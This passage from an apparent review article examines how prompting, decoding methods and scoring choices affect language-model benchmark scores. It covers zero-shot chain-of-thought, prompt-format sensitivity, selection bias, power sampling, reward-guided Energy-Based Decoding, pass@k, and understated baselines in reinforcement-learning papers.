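The zero-shot request for reasoning comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), which tested it mainly on text-davinci-002, the GPT-3 model that Raunak and colleagues later used for translation. Kojima and colleagues put "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model write its reasoning. A second prompt repeated the question, the request and the model's reasoning, then added a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" so that the model would state its answer in a form the script could read.

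The score rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of easier arithmetic problems. Prompting with eight solved examples that showed no reasoning reached only 15.6% on GSM8K and 33.8% on MultiArith. The model evidently could give the right kind of answer but usually couldn't produce the correct one in a single step.

Kojima and colleagues also compared 16 phrases on MultiArith, including these.

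| Phrase before the answer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| No phrase | 17.7 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |

Reynolds and McDonell had proposed the third phrase a year earlier without measuring its effect. Six of the phrases scored above 70%, so the gain doesn't depend on the exact wording, but the phrase does have to get the model to start working through the problem.

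Part of the reported improvement on other tests came from the second prompt, which asks for the answer. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, the zero-shot score was 12.7%, though guessing would get about half right. Reasoning raised it to 54.8%. When Kojima and colleagues changed the answer prompt to "The answer is", the score was 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it, so the whole gain had come from getting the model to answer in the right form. On MultiArith, reasoning still raised the score by 57 points after the same change.

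The gain from step-by-step prompting counts towards the elicitation gap, but the method also gives the model more computation, because each written step becomes input for the next. The higher score shows what the same weights can do with the extra computation, which is different from retrieving an answer the model already had. Other researchers have got models to produce similar reasoning by changing only the decoding rule.

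### Which changes of rank could be noise

Aali and colleagues report that three of the seven leaderboards changed order when each model got its best prompt. The table gives the scores with their 95% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | With the HELM prompt | With each model's best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | o3 Mini 77.1 ± 3.1, Claude 76.3 ± 2.7 | Claude 80.6 ± 2.5, o3 Mini 78.4 ± 3.1 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 84.0 ± 2.3, GPT-4o 81.1 ± 2.5 | GPT-4o 90.7 ± 1.8, Gemini 84.2 ± 2.3 |
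| MedCalc-Bench | o3 Mini 34.0 ± 3.0, Claude 21.0 ± 2.5 | Claude 35.3 ± 3.0, o3 Mini 34.7 ± 3.0 |

For two independent scores with margins a and b, the margin on their difference is √(a² + b²). On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini's lead was 0.8 ± 4.1 points before the change, and Claude's was 2.2 ± 4.0 after it. Neither lead is distinguishable from zero, so the reversal could easily be noise.

The GSM8K result is more reliable. Gemini's lead of 2.9 ± 3.4 points with the HELM prompt might have been luck, but GPT-4o's lead of 6.5 ± 2.9 points with better prompts almost certainly wasn't. The HELM prompt had hidden a real difference between the two models. On MedCalc-Bench, the HELM prompt had created o3 Mini's lead of 13.0 ± 3.9 points over Claude, since the two models were level with better prompts. Claude's final lead of 0.6 points is too small to show that it overtook o3 Mini.

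These margins treat the scores as independent, but the models answered the same questions. Aali and colleagues don't report a paired comparison, which would count the questions that only one of the two models got right and would probably give narrower margins.

### How much the best of five prompts overstates

BFRS and MIPROv2 choose their examples using validation questions, but Aali and colleagues then pick the best of the five methods by test score, so part of the gain may be luck.

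Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 70% with each of five prompts. On a test of 100 questions, each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points, so the five scores might be 66, 68, 70, 71 and 76. If the scores vary independently, the highest will average 1.16 standard errors above the true value, and an evaluator who reports the highest score will report about 75%. The same prompt will average 70% on new questions. With 1,000 questions, the overestimate shrinks from 5.3 points to 1.7.

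In practice the scores tend to rise and fall together, because all the prompts are tested on the same questions. A correlation of 0.75 between the scores would halve the bias from picking the best prompt, compared with independent scores. Trying more prompts increases the bias. If the scores were independent, the best of 200 equally good prompts on 100 questions would overstate the model's score by roughly 12 points.

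In the first version of Aali and colleagues' study, using Zero-Shot CoT for every model, with no selection, raises the average by 3.9 points over HELM's prompt. The gain is 4.2 points if each model uses the method with its best overall average, and 4.8 if each uses its best method on each benchmark, as in the comparison of ranks. Selection therefore adds at most about a point, some of which may be real improvement, and the main result doesn't depend on it. A two-point difference between models on a single benchmark is much less reliable.

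Choosing the prompt on separate questions removes the bias, but the evaluator has to choose again for each model. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes training models on one prompt template at a time. Even picking the best template with full knowledge of the validation scores gave no consistent gains across models, and the same template was best across models for only about 30% of the datasets.

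### Changed answers or changed marks?

The case for using several prompts rests largely on earlier findings that small changes in wording have large effects. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) took prompts with one or five solved examples and changed only their formatting, such as capitalization, spacing, or the punctuation between a label and its text. On one task, LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by 76 points. The median spread between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points. Some of that spread is the selection bias again, since even ten equally good formats would not score exactly the same on a limited set of questions.

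Formatting also changed which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points with one format, a different format gave the other model a lead of at least two points 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions instead, writing about 200 versions for each of 25 tasks. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. They recommend that people who build models measure performance by the average over many wordings, and that developers choosing a prompt for one application use the best wording. On a set of simple language tasks, LLaMA-based models matched T5-based ones when each was scored on its best wording, but were behind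 on the average. However, they tested each wording on only 100 questions, few enough for selection bias to matter, and on many of the tasks they required the output to match the reference exactly.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that marking methods like this one caused much of the reported sensitivity. They ran seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They marked the results conventionally, by comparing option probabilities or extracting the answer with a script, and also had a language model decide whether each response meant the same as the correct answer.

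With conventional marking, Gemma 2 scored from 25% (chance) to 90% on ARC-Challenge, a four-option science test, depending on the template. With the language model as judge, it averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so it was answering about nine in ten questions correctly even when conventional marking put it at chance. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. The correct figure is probably 1.7.)

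Hua and colleagues also measured how far the templates agreed on the ranking of four open models, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Benchmark | Conventional marking | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On GPQA, the ranking still depended heavily on the template after the marking improved. Agreement between the templates' rankings rises to 0.90 when Hua and colleagues include three closed models, but adding clearly stronger models makes any ranking look more stable. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional marking script could recognise equivalent expressions. Agreement was 0.96 whether the script or the judge did the marking, so a good script can do as well as a judge.

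For each benchmark, human annotators then marked one model's responses to 50 questions under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the questions got the same mark with every template, but on GPQA only 52% did, so the choice of template affected whether the model was right on about half of the GPQA questions. Hua and colleagues present these results as evidence that templates hardly matter, which is true of the average scores but not of individual answers on GPQA. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) cites several other studies in which rewording changes individual answers while the average and the rough order of the models stay the same. *The Wording Effect* (2026) therefore counts the answers that rewording corrects separately from those it makes wrong.

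This affects how much ability we can say a better prompt reveals. If two prompts solve different questions, counting every question that either solves would give a much higher total than either prompt alone. But some of those correct answers would be lucky guesses, and a user with a new question wouldn't know which prompt to trust.

### Models that reason without being asked

Most of the gain on HELM came from asking for reasoning, so models that always reason should gain much less from a better prompt. Ku (2026) tested this in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, using eight reasoning models on the American law school admission test. One prompt asked for the answer, another described an expert instructor and a detailed method, and the third allowed only a single letter as the response. The table shows the percentage of 1,037 questions answered correctly.

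| Model | Plain | Expert method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.6 |

GPT-5 had almost no room to improve, so its result gives little evidence about whether a better prompt could help. The 7B model had plenty of room, but the expert prompt raised its score by only 1.2 points, well within chance. Even requiring a single-letter answer did no harm, because the models reason before they write the letter.

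Switching the reasoning off did lower scores, from 98.8% to 95.5% for GPT-5 and from 97.9% to 95.4% for Claude Opus 4. On a separate test of 77 questions, released after the models' training data ended, GPT-5 lost 5.2 points and Claude Opus 4 lost 7.8. For these models, switching reasoning on or off affects scores more than how the evaluator words the question.

*CombEval* (2026), a benchmark of counting problems, found a similar result. Each model scored about the same on the original problems as on natural-language rewrites of them. But for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a Gemini 3 Flash preview, the share of problems solved in both versions was clearly lower than the score on either version. The strongest models were more consistent between versions.

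The main evidence against this optimistic view is *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026). *Brittlebench* altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers, and recorded the largest drop in accuracy within each group of alterations. These are the average drops in points.

| Model | Typos, spacing and similar | Extra symbols around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
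|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos and missing words make a question harder to read, so the first column partly measures the difficulty of the altered questions. Taking the largest drop in each group also overstates how much the alterations hurt performance, just as taking the best prompt overstates ability. A single alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, but even a swap between two closely matched models counts as a change.

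Romanou and colleagues attribute more than a quarter of the variance in the two closed models' results to wording, and about half in most of the open models' results. This doesn't mean that wording determines half of a model's score. If a model answered every question correctly in 90% of that question's versions, wording would account for all of the variance, yet the model's average could still be 90% for each kind of alteration.

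Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step made it more accurate, but the drop caused by three of the word-level changes only shrank from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Reasoning therefore seems to help little with damaged questions, even if it makes the wording of the instruction matter less. GPT-5's drop of 5.7 points under paraphrase is harder to compare with Ku's results, because Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. They note that many evaluators do the same to save computing costs. These evaluators may lose some of the points that Aali and colleagues recovered by asking older models to reason.

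## Base models under sampling and reward-guided decoding

Aali and colleagues got most of their gain by asking instruction-tuned models to reason, but a base model may continue the text of a question instead of answering it. Wang and colleagues give examples. Qwen3-8B-Base followed a mathematics problem with "Also, write an incorrect answer", which reads like more of the question, and then got the problem wrong. Llama 3 8B added a fifth option, "E) 32", to a chemistry question with options A to D, and followed another with a reference to a textbook. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, only 3.2% of its outputs contained the boxed answer that the test requires.

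Researchers have tried to get answers from base models by changing only the decoding. One method changes the first token, another favours whole answers to which the model assigns high probability, and a third uses a second model to score the output.

### Starting from a less likely word

Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, put "Q:" before each question and "A:" after it so that the model would answer. They then considered first tokens for the answer besides the most likely one.

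1. The evaluator takes the ten most probable first tokens.
2. The model continues greedily from each, which gives ten answers.
3. For each token of the final answer, the evaluator subtracts the runner-up's probability from the top token's. The average difference is the model's confidence.
4. The evaluator keeps the answer with the highest confidence.

In one example, PaLM-2 Large, a Google base model, was asked for the price of 16 glasses at $5 each when every second glass costs 60% of that. Greedy decoding gave "$60.00", with a confidence of 0.029. When decoding started from the tenth most likely first token instead, the response began "We can calculate", worked through the prices and reached the correct answer, $64, with a confidence of 0.994.

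On GSM8K, the method raised PaLM-2 Large from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% scored by its instruction-tuned version. Mistral 7B rose from 9.9% to 25.1%. Ordinary sampling with Mistral scored only 4.9% to 7.5%, because the model strongly tends to start with a direct answer.

Accuracy depends heavily on the rule for choosing among the ten paths. On the first 100 questions, PaLM-2 Large scored 44% with greedy decoding, 37% when Wang and Zhou picked the most probable of the ten answers, and 72% when they picked the most confident. Choosing by confidence may work mainly because it favors paths in which the model has shown its working. In the glasses example, the model had calculated 64 before it stated the answer, so it was almost certain to repeat that number, and would have been even if the calculation had been wrong.

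The method uses no outside information except a rule for finding the answer in the text, so its gain counts towards the elicitation gap. A prompt can achieve much of the same gain. With "Let's think step by step", PaLM-2 Large scored 75.1% using a single greedy answer, though Mistral scored only 17.5%.

The gains shrank on harder problems. PaLM-2 Large's accuracy at tracking a coin rose from 70% to 94% with two possible flips, but only from 48% to 55%, close to chance, with four. Wang and Zhou found that the model struggled to produce correct reasoning on any of the ten paths once a task needed three or more steps.

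In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. The trained model consistently began its responses with "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its average accuracy from 10.0% to 13.2% on 120 problems from AIME, a hard American school math competition, which is about a third of the gain from training. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because "Alright, I" gave only 11.6% and repeated runs of the base model without a forced opening ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3%.

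### Sharpening whole answers

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether a base model could match one trained with reinforcement learning if the evaluator simply sampled its more probable answers more often. If the model gives a complete answer y the probability p(y), they sample instead from the power distribution

π(y) ∝ p(y)^α, with α = 4.

If one answer was twice as probable as another, it is now 16 times as probable.

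A low temperature also favours likely text, but it works one token at a time, without accounting for what can follow. The invented model that translates "Très bien" starts with "Very" (0.40) or "All" (0.35). After "All", it writes "right" with a probability of 0.90 and one other word with 0.10. After "Very", it writes "good" with 0.40 and six other words with 0.10 each. Setting T = 0.5 squares the probabilities of the first words, which widens the lead of "Very". The power distribution with α = 2 squares the probability of each complete string instead. The strings that start with "All" add up to 0.35² × (0.90² + 0.10²) = 0.100, and those that start with "Very" to 0.40² × (0.40² + 6 × 0.10²) = 0.035. "All" becomes almost three times as likely as "Very" because it leads to one very probable string.

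Real answers involve far too many strings to add up, so Karan and Du used Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard method that needs only the ratio between two probabilities.

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The sampler picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The sampler accepts the new version with probability min(1, [p(new) / p(old)]^α × q(old) / q(new)), where q is the probability of proposing each version from the other. The q terms correct for the fact that the model proposes some versions more often than others.
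4. After ten attempts at rewriting, the model adds the next block.

On MATH-500, this method generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary decoding. Karan and Du compared it with training the same models on mathematics problems using GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems. The scores are percentages.

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
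|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Karan and Du conclude that base models are much more capable than current sampling methods reveal. But lowering the temperature alone produced 77% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain on MATH-500 and 63% of Qwen2.5-7B's. Power sampling added three to eight points over low-temperature sampling. Its largest lead over GRPO was 59.8 points, for Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval, partly because GRPO had made that model worse at programming. Phi-3.5-mini is also an instruction-tuned model, not a base model.

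Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with stronger baselines. Greedy decoding ran once, and the other scores for the untrained models average eight runs.

| Model and test | Greedy | Sampling at T = 0.6 | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MATH-500 | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
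| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

On MATH-500, power sampling again gained a few points, but only 18% to 27% as many as reinforcement learning. For the two Qwen models Karan and Du tested, the shares were 61% and 70%, measured from low-temperature sampling. On AIME, power sampling did not consistently improve on greedy decoding. The share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Sharpening may favour repetitive text, as beam search does, because such text can be very probable.

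The sampler may also have stopped well short of the power distribution it targets. Zhang and colleagues kept Karan and Du's 16 blocks and ten attempts per block, but allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens instead of 3,072. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sample Where You Struggle* that the sampler is slow because it rewrites from positions chosen uniformly, while the power distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few uncertain points. The sampler in *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution and is 7 to 40 times faster, with comparable accuracy.

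### Energy-Based Decoding

Power sampling can only strengthen what the base model already finds probable, and that may be a continuation of the question. Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward model, a separate network that scores how good a response is. Their method, Energy-Based Decoding (EBD), dates from May 2026. For a prompt x, it aims to sample from

π(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) exp(β S(y)), with β = 3.5.

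S(y) is the answer's standardised reward. Setting β = 0 would give the base model's own distribution, and a larger β gives the reward more influence. The sampler resembles Karan and Du's.

1. The base model writes four answers, and the reward model scores them. EBD computes the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards and keeps the best answer.
2. EBD divides that answer into 12 blocks and picks a boundary at random. The base model rewrites everything after it.
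3. The reward model scores the new version. S is the reward minus the mean from step 1, divided by the standard deviation.
4. EBD accepts the new version with probability min(1, exp(β [S(new) − S(old)])).
5. After 12 attempts at rewriting, EBD returns the current answer.

The acceptance rule omits the base model's probabilities because the model already proposes each ending in proportion to its probability. Including them in the rule would wrongly count them twice.

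Suppose the four answers have rewards of 9, 3, 3 and 1. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3, and EBD keeps the answer with a reward of 9. EBD always accepts a rewritten version with a reward above 9. If the rewritten version has a reward of 8.4, its standardised score is 0.2 lower, and EBD accepts it with probability exp(3.5 × −0.2) = 0.50. If the reward is 6, the standardised score is 1 lower and the probability falls to exp(−3.5) = 0.03, so EBD rarely accepts a large drop in reward.

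Wang and colleagues tested five base models. In the table, "objective" is the average percentage score on GPQA, MATH-500 and HumanEval. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 everyday requests, and its score reflects how often a language model picks the tested model's response over GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Base model | Objective: default | Objective: power | Objective: EBD | AlpacaEval: default | AlpacaEval: power | AlpacaEval: EBD |
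|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5 | 19.5 | 26.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.8 | 12.6 | 16.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 51.3 | 55.7 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 54.4 | 62.2 | 63.2 | 8.8 | 29.2 | 44.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 32.9 | 38.2 | 53.8 | 14.6 | 12.7 | 28.2 |

EBD had the best average in every row. For Qwen3-8B-Base on the objective tests, it took about 11 times as long as default decoding, while power sampling took about 41 times as long. Three of the eight authors, including the first, belong to Alibaba's Qwen team, which has an interest in evaluations that show its models at their best. However, Olmo had the largest gain on the objective tests.

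Some of the gain comes from a weak baseline, since the default condition samples at T = 1. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 69.0% that way on MATH-500, against 79.2% with EBD. Zhang and colleagues measured 74.6% for the same model with greedy decoding, though with a different prompt. The MATH-500 results for Qwen2.5-7B also conflict. Its score rises from 55.8% to 72.0% in the main comparison, but only from 62.8% to 64.8% in an analysis of answer formats, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

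They also report that EBD makes base models behave more like their instruction-tuned counterparts. On 1,000 questions, they correlated whether each base model was right with whether its counterpart was. The average correlation over five pairs rose from 0.256 to 0.385 with EBD. Part of this rise may simply reflect base models answering more questions correctly, because a large gap in accuracy limits how high the correlation can be. If a base model answers 2% of questions correctly and its counterpart 50%, the correlation can't exceed 0.14, even if the counterpart gets all of those 2% right. If the base model answers 10% correctly, the limit rises to 0.33.

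### One success in k tries

Wang and colleagues call EBD a fairer evaluation of what a base model can do. But the score also depends on the reward model, and a good enough reward model can make a base model look knowledgeable when it isn't. Suppose a base model guesses at random on four-option questions. If it generates four answers and the reward model can always identify the correct option, the pair will score 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68%. With 16 answers, it will score 99%.

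The metric pass@k uses such a perfect judge openly. It counts a question as solved if any of k samples is correct, so the answer key does the choosing. Evaluators usually draw n samples, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. If 2 of 16 samples are correct, pass@1 is 12.5% and pass@4 is 1 − 1,001/1,820 = 45%.

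Zhang and colleagues computed pass@k on the 120 AIME problems for Qwen3-4B before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |

With enough attempts, the base model solves as many problems as the trained one. Many researchers infer that training mostly helps a model produce on the first attempt solutions it could already find. This inference matters for studies that measure training gains from base-model scores. Guessing explains part of a high pass@256, but probably not most of it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. A model that can narrow the range would guess correctly more often, still without solving the problem.

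By the same measure, power sampling made Qwen3-4B more reliable but did not increase the number of problems it could solve. With eight attempts per problem, the model solved 400 of the MATH-500 problems at least once using power sampling and 408 using ordinary sampling. Karan and Du's pass@k results on MATH-500 are more favourable to power sampling, which stayed ahead of both GRPO and the base model until the base model caught up at large k.

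### The best of N answers

Users have no answer key, so best-of-N sampling uses a reward model to score N independent answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that drawing more samples makes a correct answer more likely to appear but doesn't ensure that the selector picks it. Best-of-N accuracy therefore can't exceed pass@N.

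A larger N can even lower the score. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the choice as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring wrong ones. If the reward model occasionally scores a wrong answer above every correct one, a large enough sample will contain such an answer, and the selector will choose it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the same warning about flawed reward models. EBD has this weakness too, although it uses only 16 answers, four at the start and 12 rewrites.

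Best-of-16 with the same reward model would thus be the natural baseline for EBD, but Wang and colleagues discuss best-of-N without reporting a result for it. Their experiments suggest it would do well. When they searched for good settings, starting from 25 answers instead of four gave the best accuracy, 81.4%, while changing anything else gave at most 79.6%. In one of their published examples, EBD rejected every rewrite, so its output was the best of the first four answers. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Talwar, Nemeth and Moss in which best-of-N recovered most of the gains from power sampling.

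Wang and colleagues say they used a validation set to choose the method's settings, but the accuracy on that set at the chosen settings, 79.2%, is exactly the score they report for Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH-500. If the two sets of questions were the same, the method was tuned on the questions used to test it.

### Whose ability does the score measure?

The base model writes every word of an EBD answer, but this doesn't settle how much of the gain comes from the base model, because a small amount of outside guidance in the right places can produce most of a gain. In another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base wrote 96% of the tokens on AIME, and its trained version supplied the other 4%, at the points where the two models' most likely tokens differed. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Few people would say that the base model itself had scored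 18.4%.

A judge that only selects among a model's answers has less influence on the result than one that writes answers itself. Even a perfect judge picking from N independent answers can multiply the chance of a correct answer by at most N. On a multiple-choice question with four options, that is enough to make a model that is only guessing appear to know the answer. It is not enough for a page of correct algebra, which a model without the relevant knowledge would almost never write. EBD can go somewhat beyond this limit because it keeps the good beginnings of answers and rewrites the rest.

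The weaker models' gains on GPQA are not evidence of knowledge. Llama 3 8B rose from 15.2% to 23.7% and Mistral 7B from 16.7% to 24.1%, both still below the 25% expected from guessing. Their scores rose because EBD made them choose an option more often. Three of the published successes for Llama 3 8B consist only of a boxed letter. In a fourth, the model named the compound in option B but got credit for option C.

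Format also explains much of the results on MATH-500. With EBD, the share of Llama 3 8B's outputs that contained a boxed answer rose from 3.2% to 28.5%, but the share of correct answers rose only from 1.6% to 4.2%. About one in ten of the additional boxed answers was right, compared with about one in forty for Llama 3.1 8B. The reward model favoured outputs that looked like answers, and EBD uncovered little hidden mathematical ability. This makes it less surprising that a reward model with 0.6 billion parameters worked about as well as one with 8 billion, since recognising a complete answer is easier than checking a proof.

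The jump on AlpacaEval from 8.8 to 44.5 may overstate the improvement, because EBD selects for something close to the benchmark's own scoring rule. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between responses, and AlpacaEval's judge also compares responses. Power sampling, which uses no reward model, offers a rough check. It raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score to 29.2, achieving 57% of EBD's gain, so the model could clearly write much better responses than its default score suggested. On the objective tests, it produced 72% of EBD's gain for Qwen2.5-7B but only 25% for Olmo. On AlpacaEval, it lowered the scores of three of the five models.

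Only the part of EBD's gain that needs no outside judgement counts towards the elicitation gap. Wang and colleagues' results don't isolate that part, but running EBD with a sham reward that checks only whether an answer is complete and well formed would largely do so. If the sham reward recovered most of the gain, the base model had mainly needed help producing a complete, well-formed answer. If it didn't, the reward model was probably recognising correct answers, and the score reflects the combined ability of both models.

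### One greedy answer or many

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should stop relying on a single greedy answer per question, because it understates both what a model can do and how easily it fails. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in three of ten samples and another in six. Under greedy decoding, it may get the first question wrong and the second right. The evaluator then misses a 30% chance of success on the first and a 40% chance of failure on the second.

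Joshi and colleagues report that models which seem perfectly reliable on a benchmark's standard prompts often fail when the evaluator paraphrases or reorders those prompts. They also report that some abilities that emerge as models grow can be seen under repeated sampling but do not show in scores from greedy decoding. Safety tests can miss dangerous outputs that are too rare to appear in a single run.

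Fragility to paraphrase doesn't depend on sampling, though, since an evaluator can reword a prompt and still decode greedily. Greedy decoding also doesn't always give the lower score. It beat every ordinary form of sampling that Wang and Zhou tried with Mistral 7B on GSM8K, and it beat sampling at T = 0.6 for Qwen3-4B on both AIME sets. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so one lucky answer raises a greedy score by 3.3 points.

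A greedy run isn't perfectly repeatable either. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe in which the next word is "eggs" with probability 0.500 or "butter" with probability 0.499. Computers round as they add, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of addition, which can change with the other requests a server is handling. That difference is enough to swap the two words, and the rest of the text may then differ completely. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by more than ten points between supposedly identical runs at T = 0.

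Averaging accuracy over many samples, as Zhang and colleagues did for pass@1, avoids most of these problems and needs no judge. It estimates how often a user would get a correct answer from a single try. Pass@k on the same samples then shows how many more questions the model can sometimes solve, provided the evaluator also reports how many of them guessing would solve.

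## Post-training gains measured from baselines that were too low

Researchers often measure the gains from post-training against the base model's score. An elicitation gap in that baseline makes the training look more effective than it was. Suppose a base model can score 64% with a suitable prompt, but researchers report 49%. If the model scores 78% after training, they will credit training with 29 points, although the better prompt alone would have added 15 of them.

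### Seven papers and their starting scores

In 2025, several papers reported that reinforcement learning greatly improved models' mathematics even when the rewards carried little or no information about the right answers. *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven popular reinforcement-learning papers. It compared each paper's score for the untrained model with either the developer's figure or the results of standardised tests in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Most of the papers' scores for the untrained models were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in a proper test.

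One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including random ones. Its starting score on MATH-500 was 49.4%, according to Graphcore Research's summary, compared with 64.3% in the standardised test. Another paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem and reported a rise from 36.0% to 73.6%, according to Baobao Algorithm Notes in *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?* *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave the same untrained model only the question, and it scored 61.8%. The last column below measures each gain from the higher starting score.

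| Training | Reported start (%) | Re-measured start (%) | After training (%) | Claimed gain | Gain from re-measured start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correct rewards | 49.4 | 64.3 | 78.2 | 28.8 | 13.9 |
| 7B, rewards for wrong answers | 49.4 | 64.3 | 74.0 | 24.6 | 9.7 |
| 7B, random rewards | 49.4 | 64.3 | 70.8 | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| 7B, rewards for format only | 49.4 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 16.4 | 1.5 |
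| 1.5B, one training problem | 36.0 | 61.8 | 73.6 | 37.6 | 11.8 |

A baseline that is too low also makes different training methods look more alike, because it adds the same number of points to each gain. Random rewards achieved 74% of the gain from correct rewards relative to the reported baseline, but 47% relative to the re-measured one. Rewarding only the format brought the model to about the score it could already reach without training.

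A commenter on *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations* pointed out that this comparison mixes test procedures. A better procedure might add 15 points to the trained models too, which would leave the claimed gains intact. Chandak and his co-authors agreed that rerunning all the models would be best, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained weights weren't public. They also cited two other papers that measured the untrained 7B model at 64.8% and 63.6%. The higher starting score is therefore well supported, but the gains in the last column may be too small.

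### What the template does to Qwen2.5

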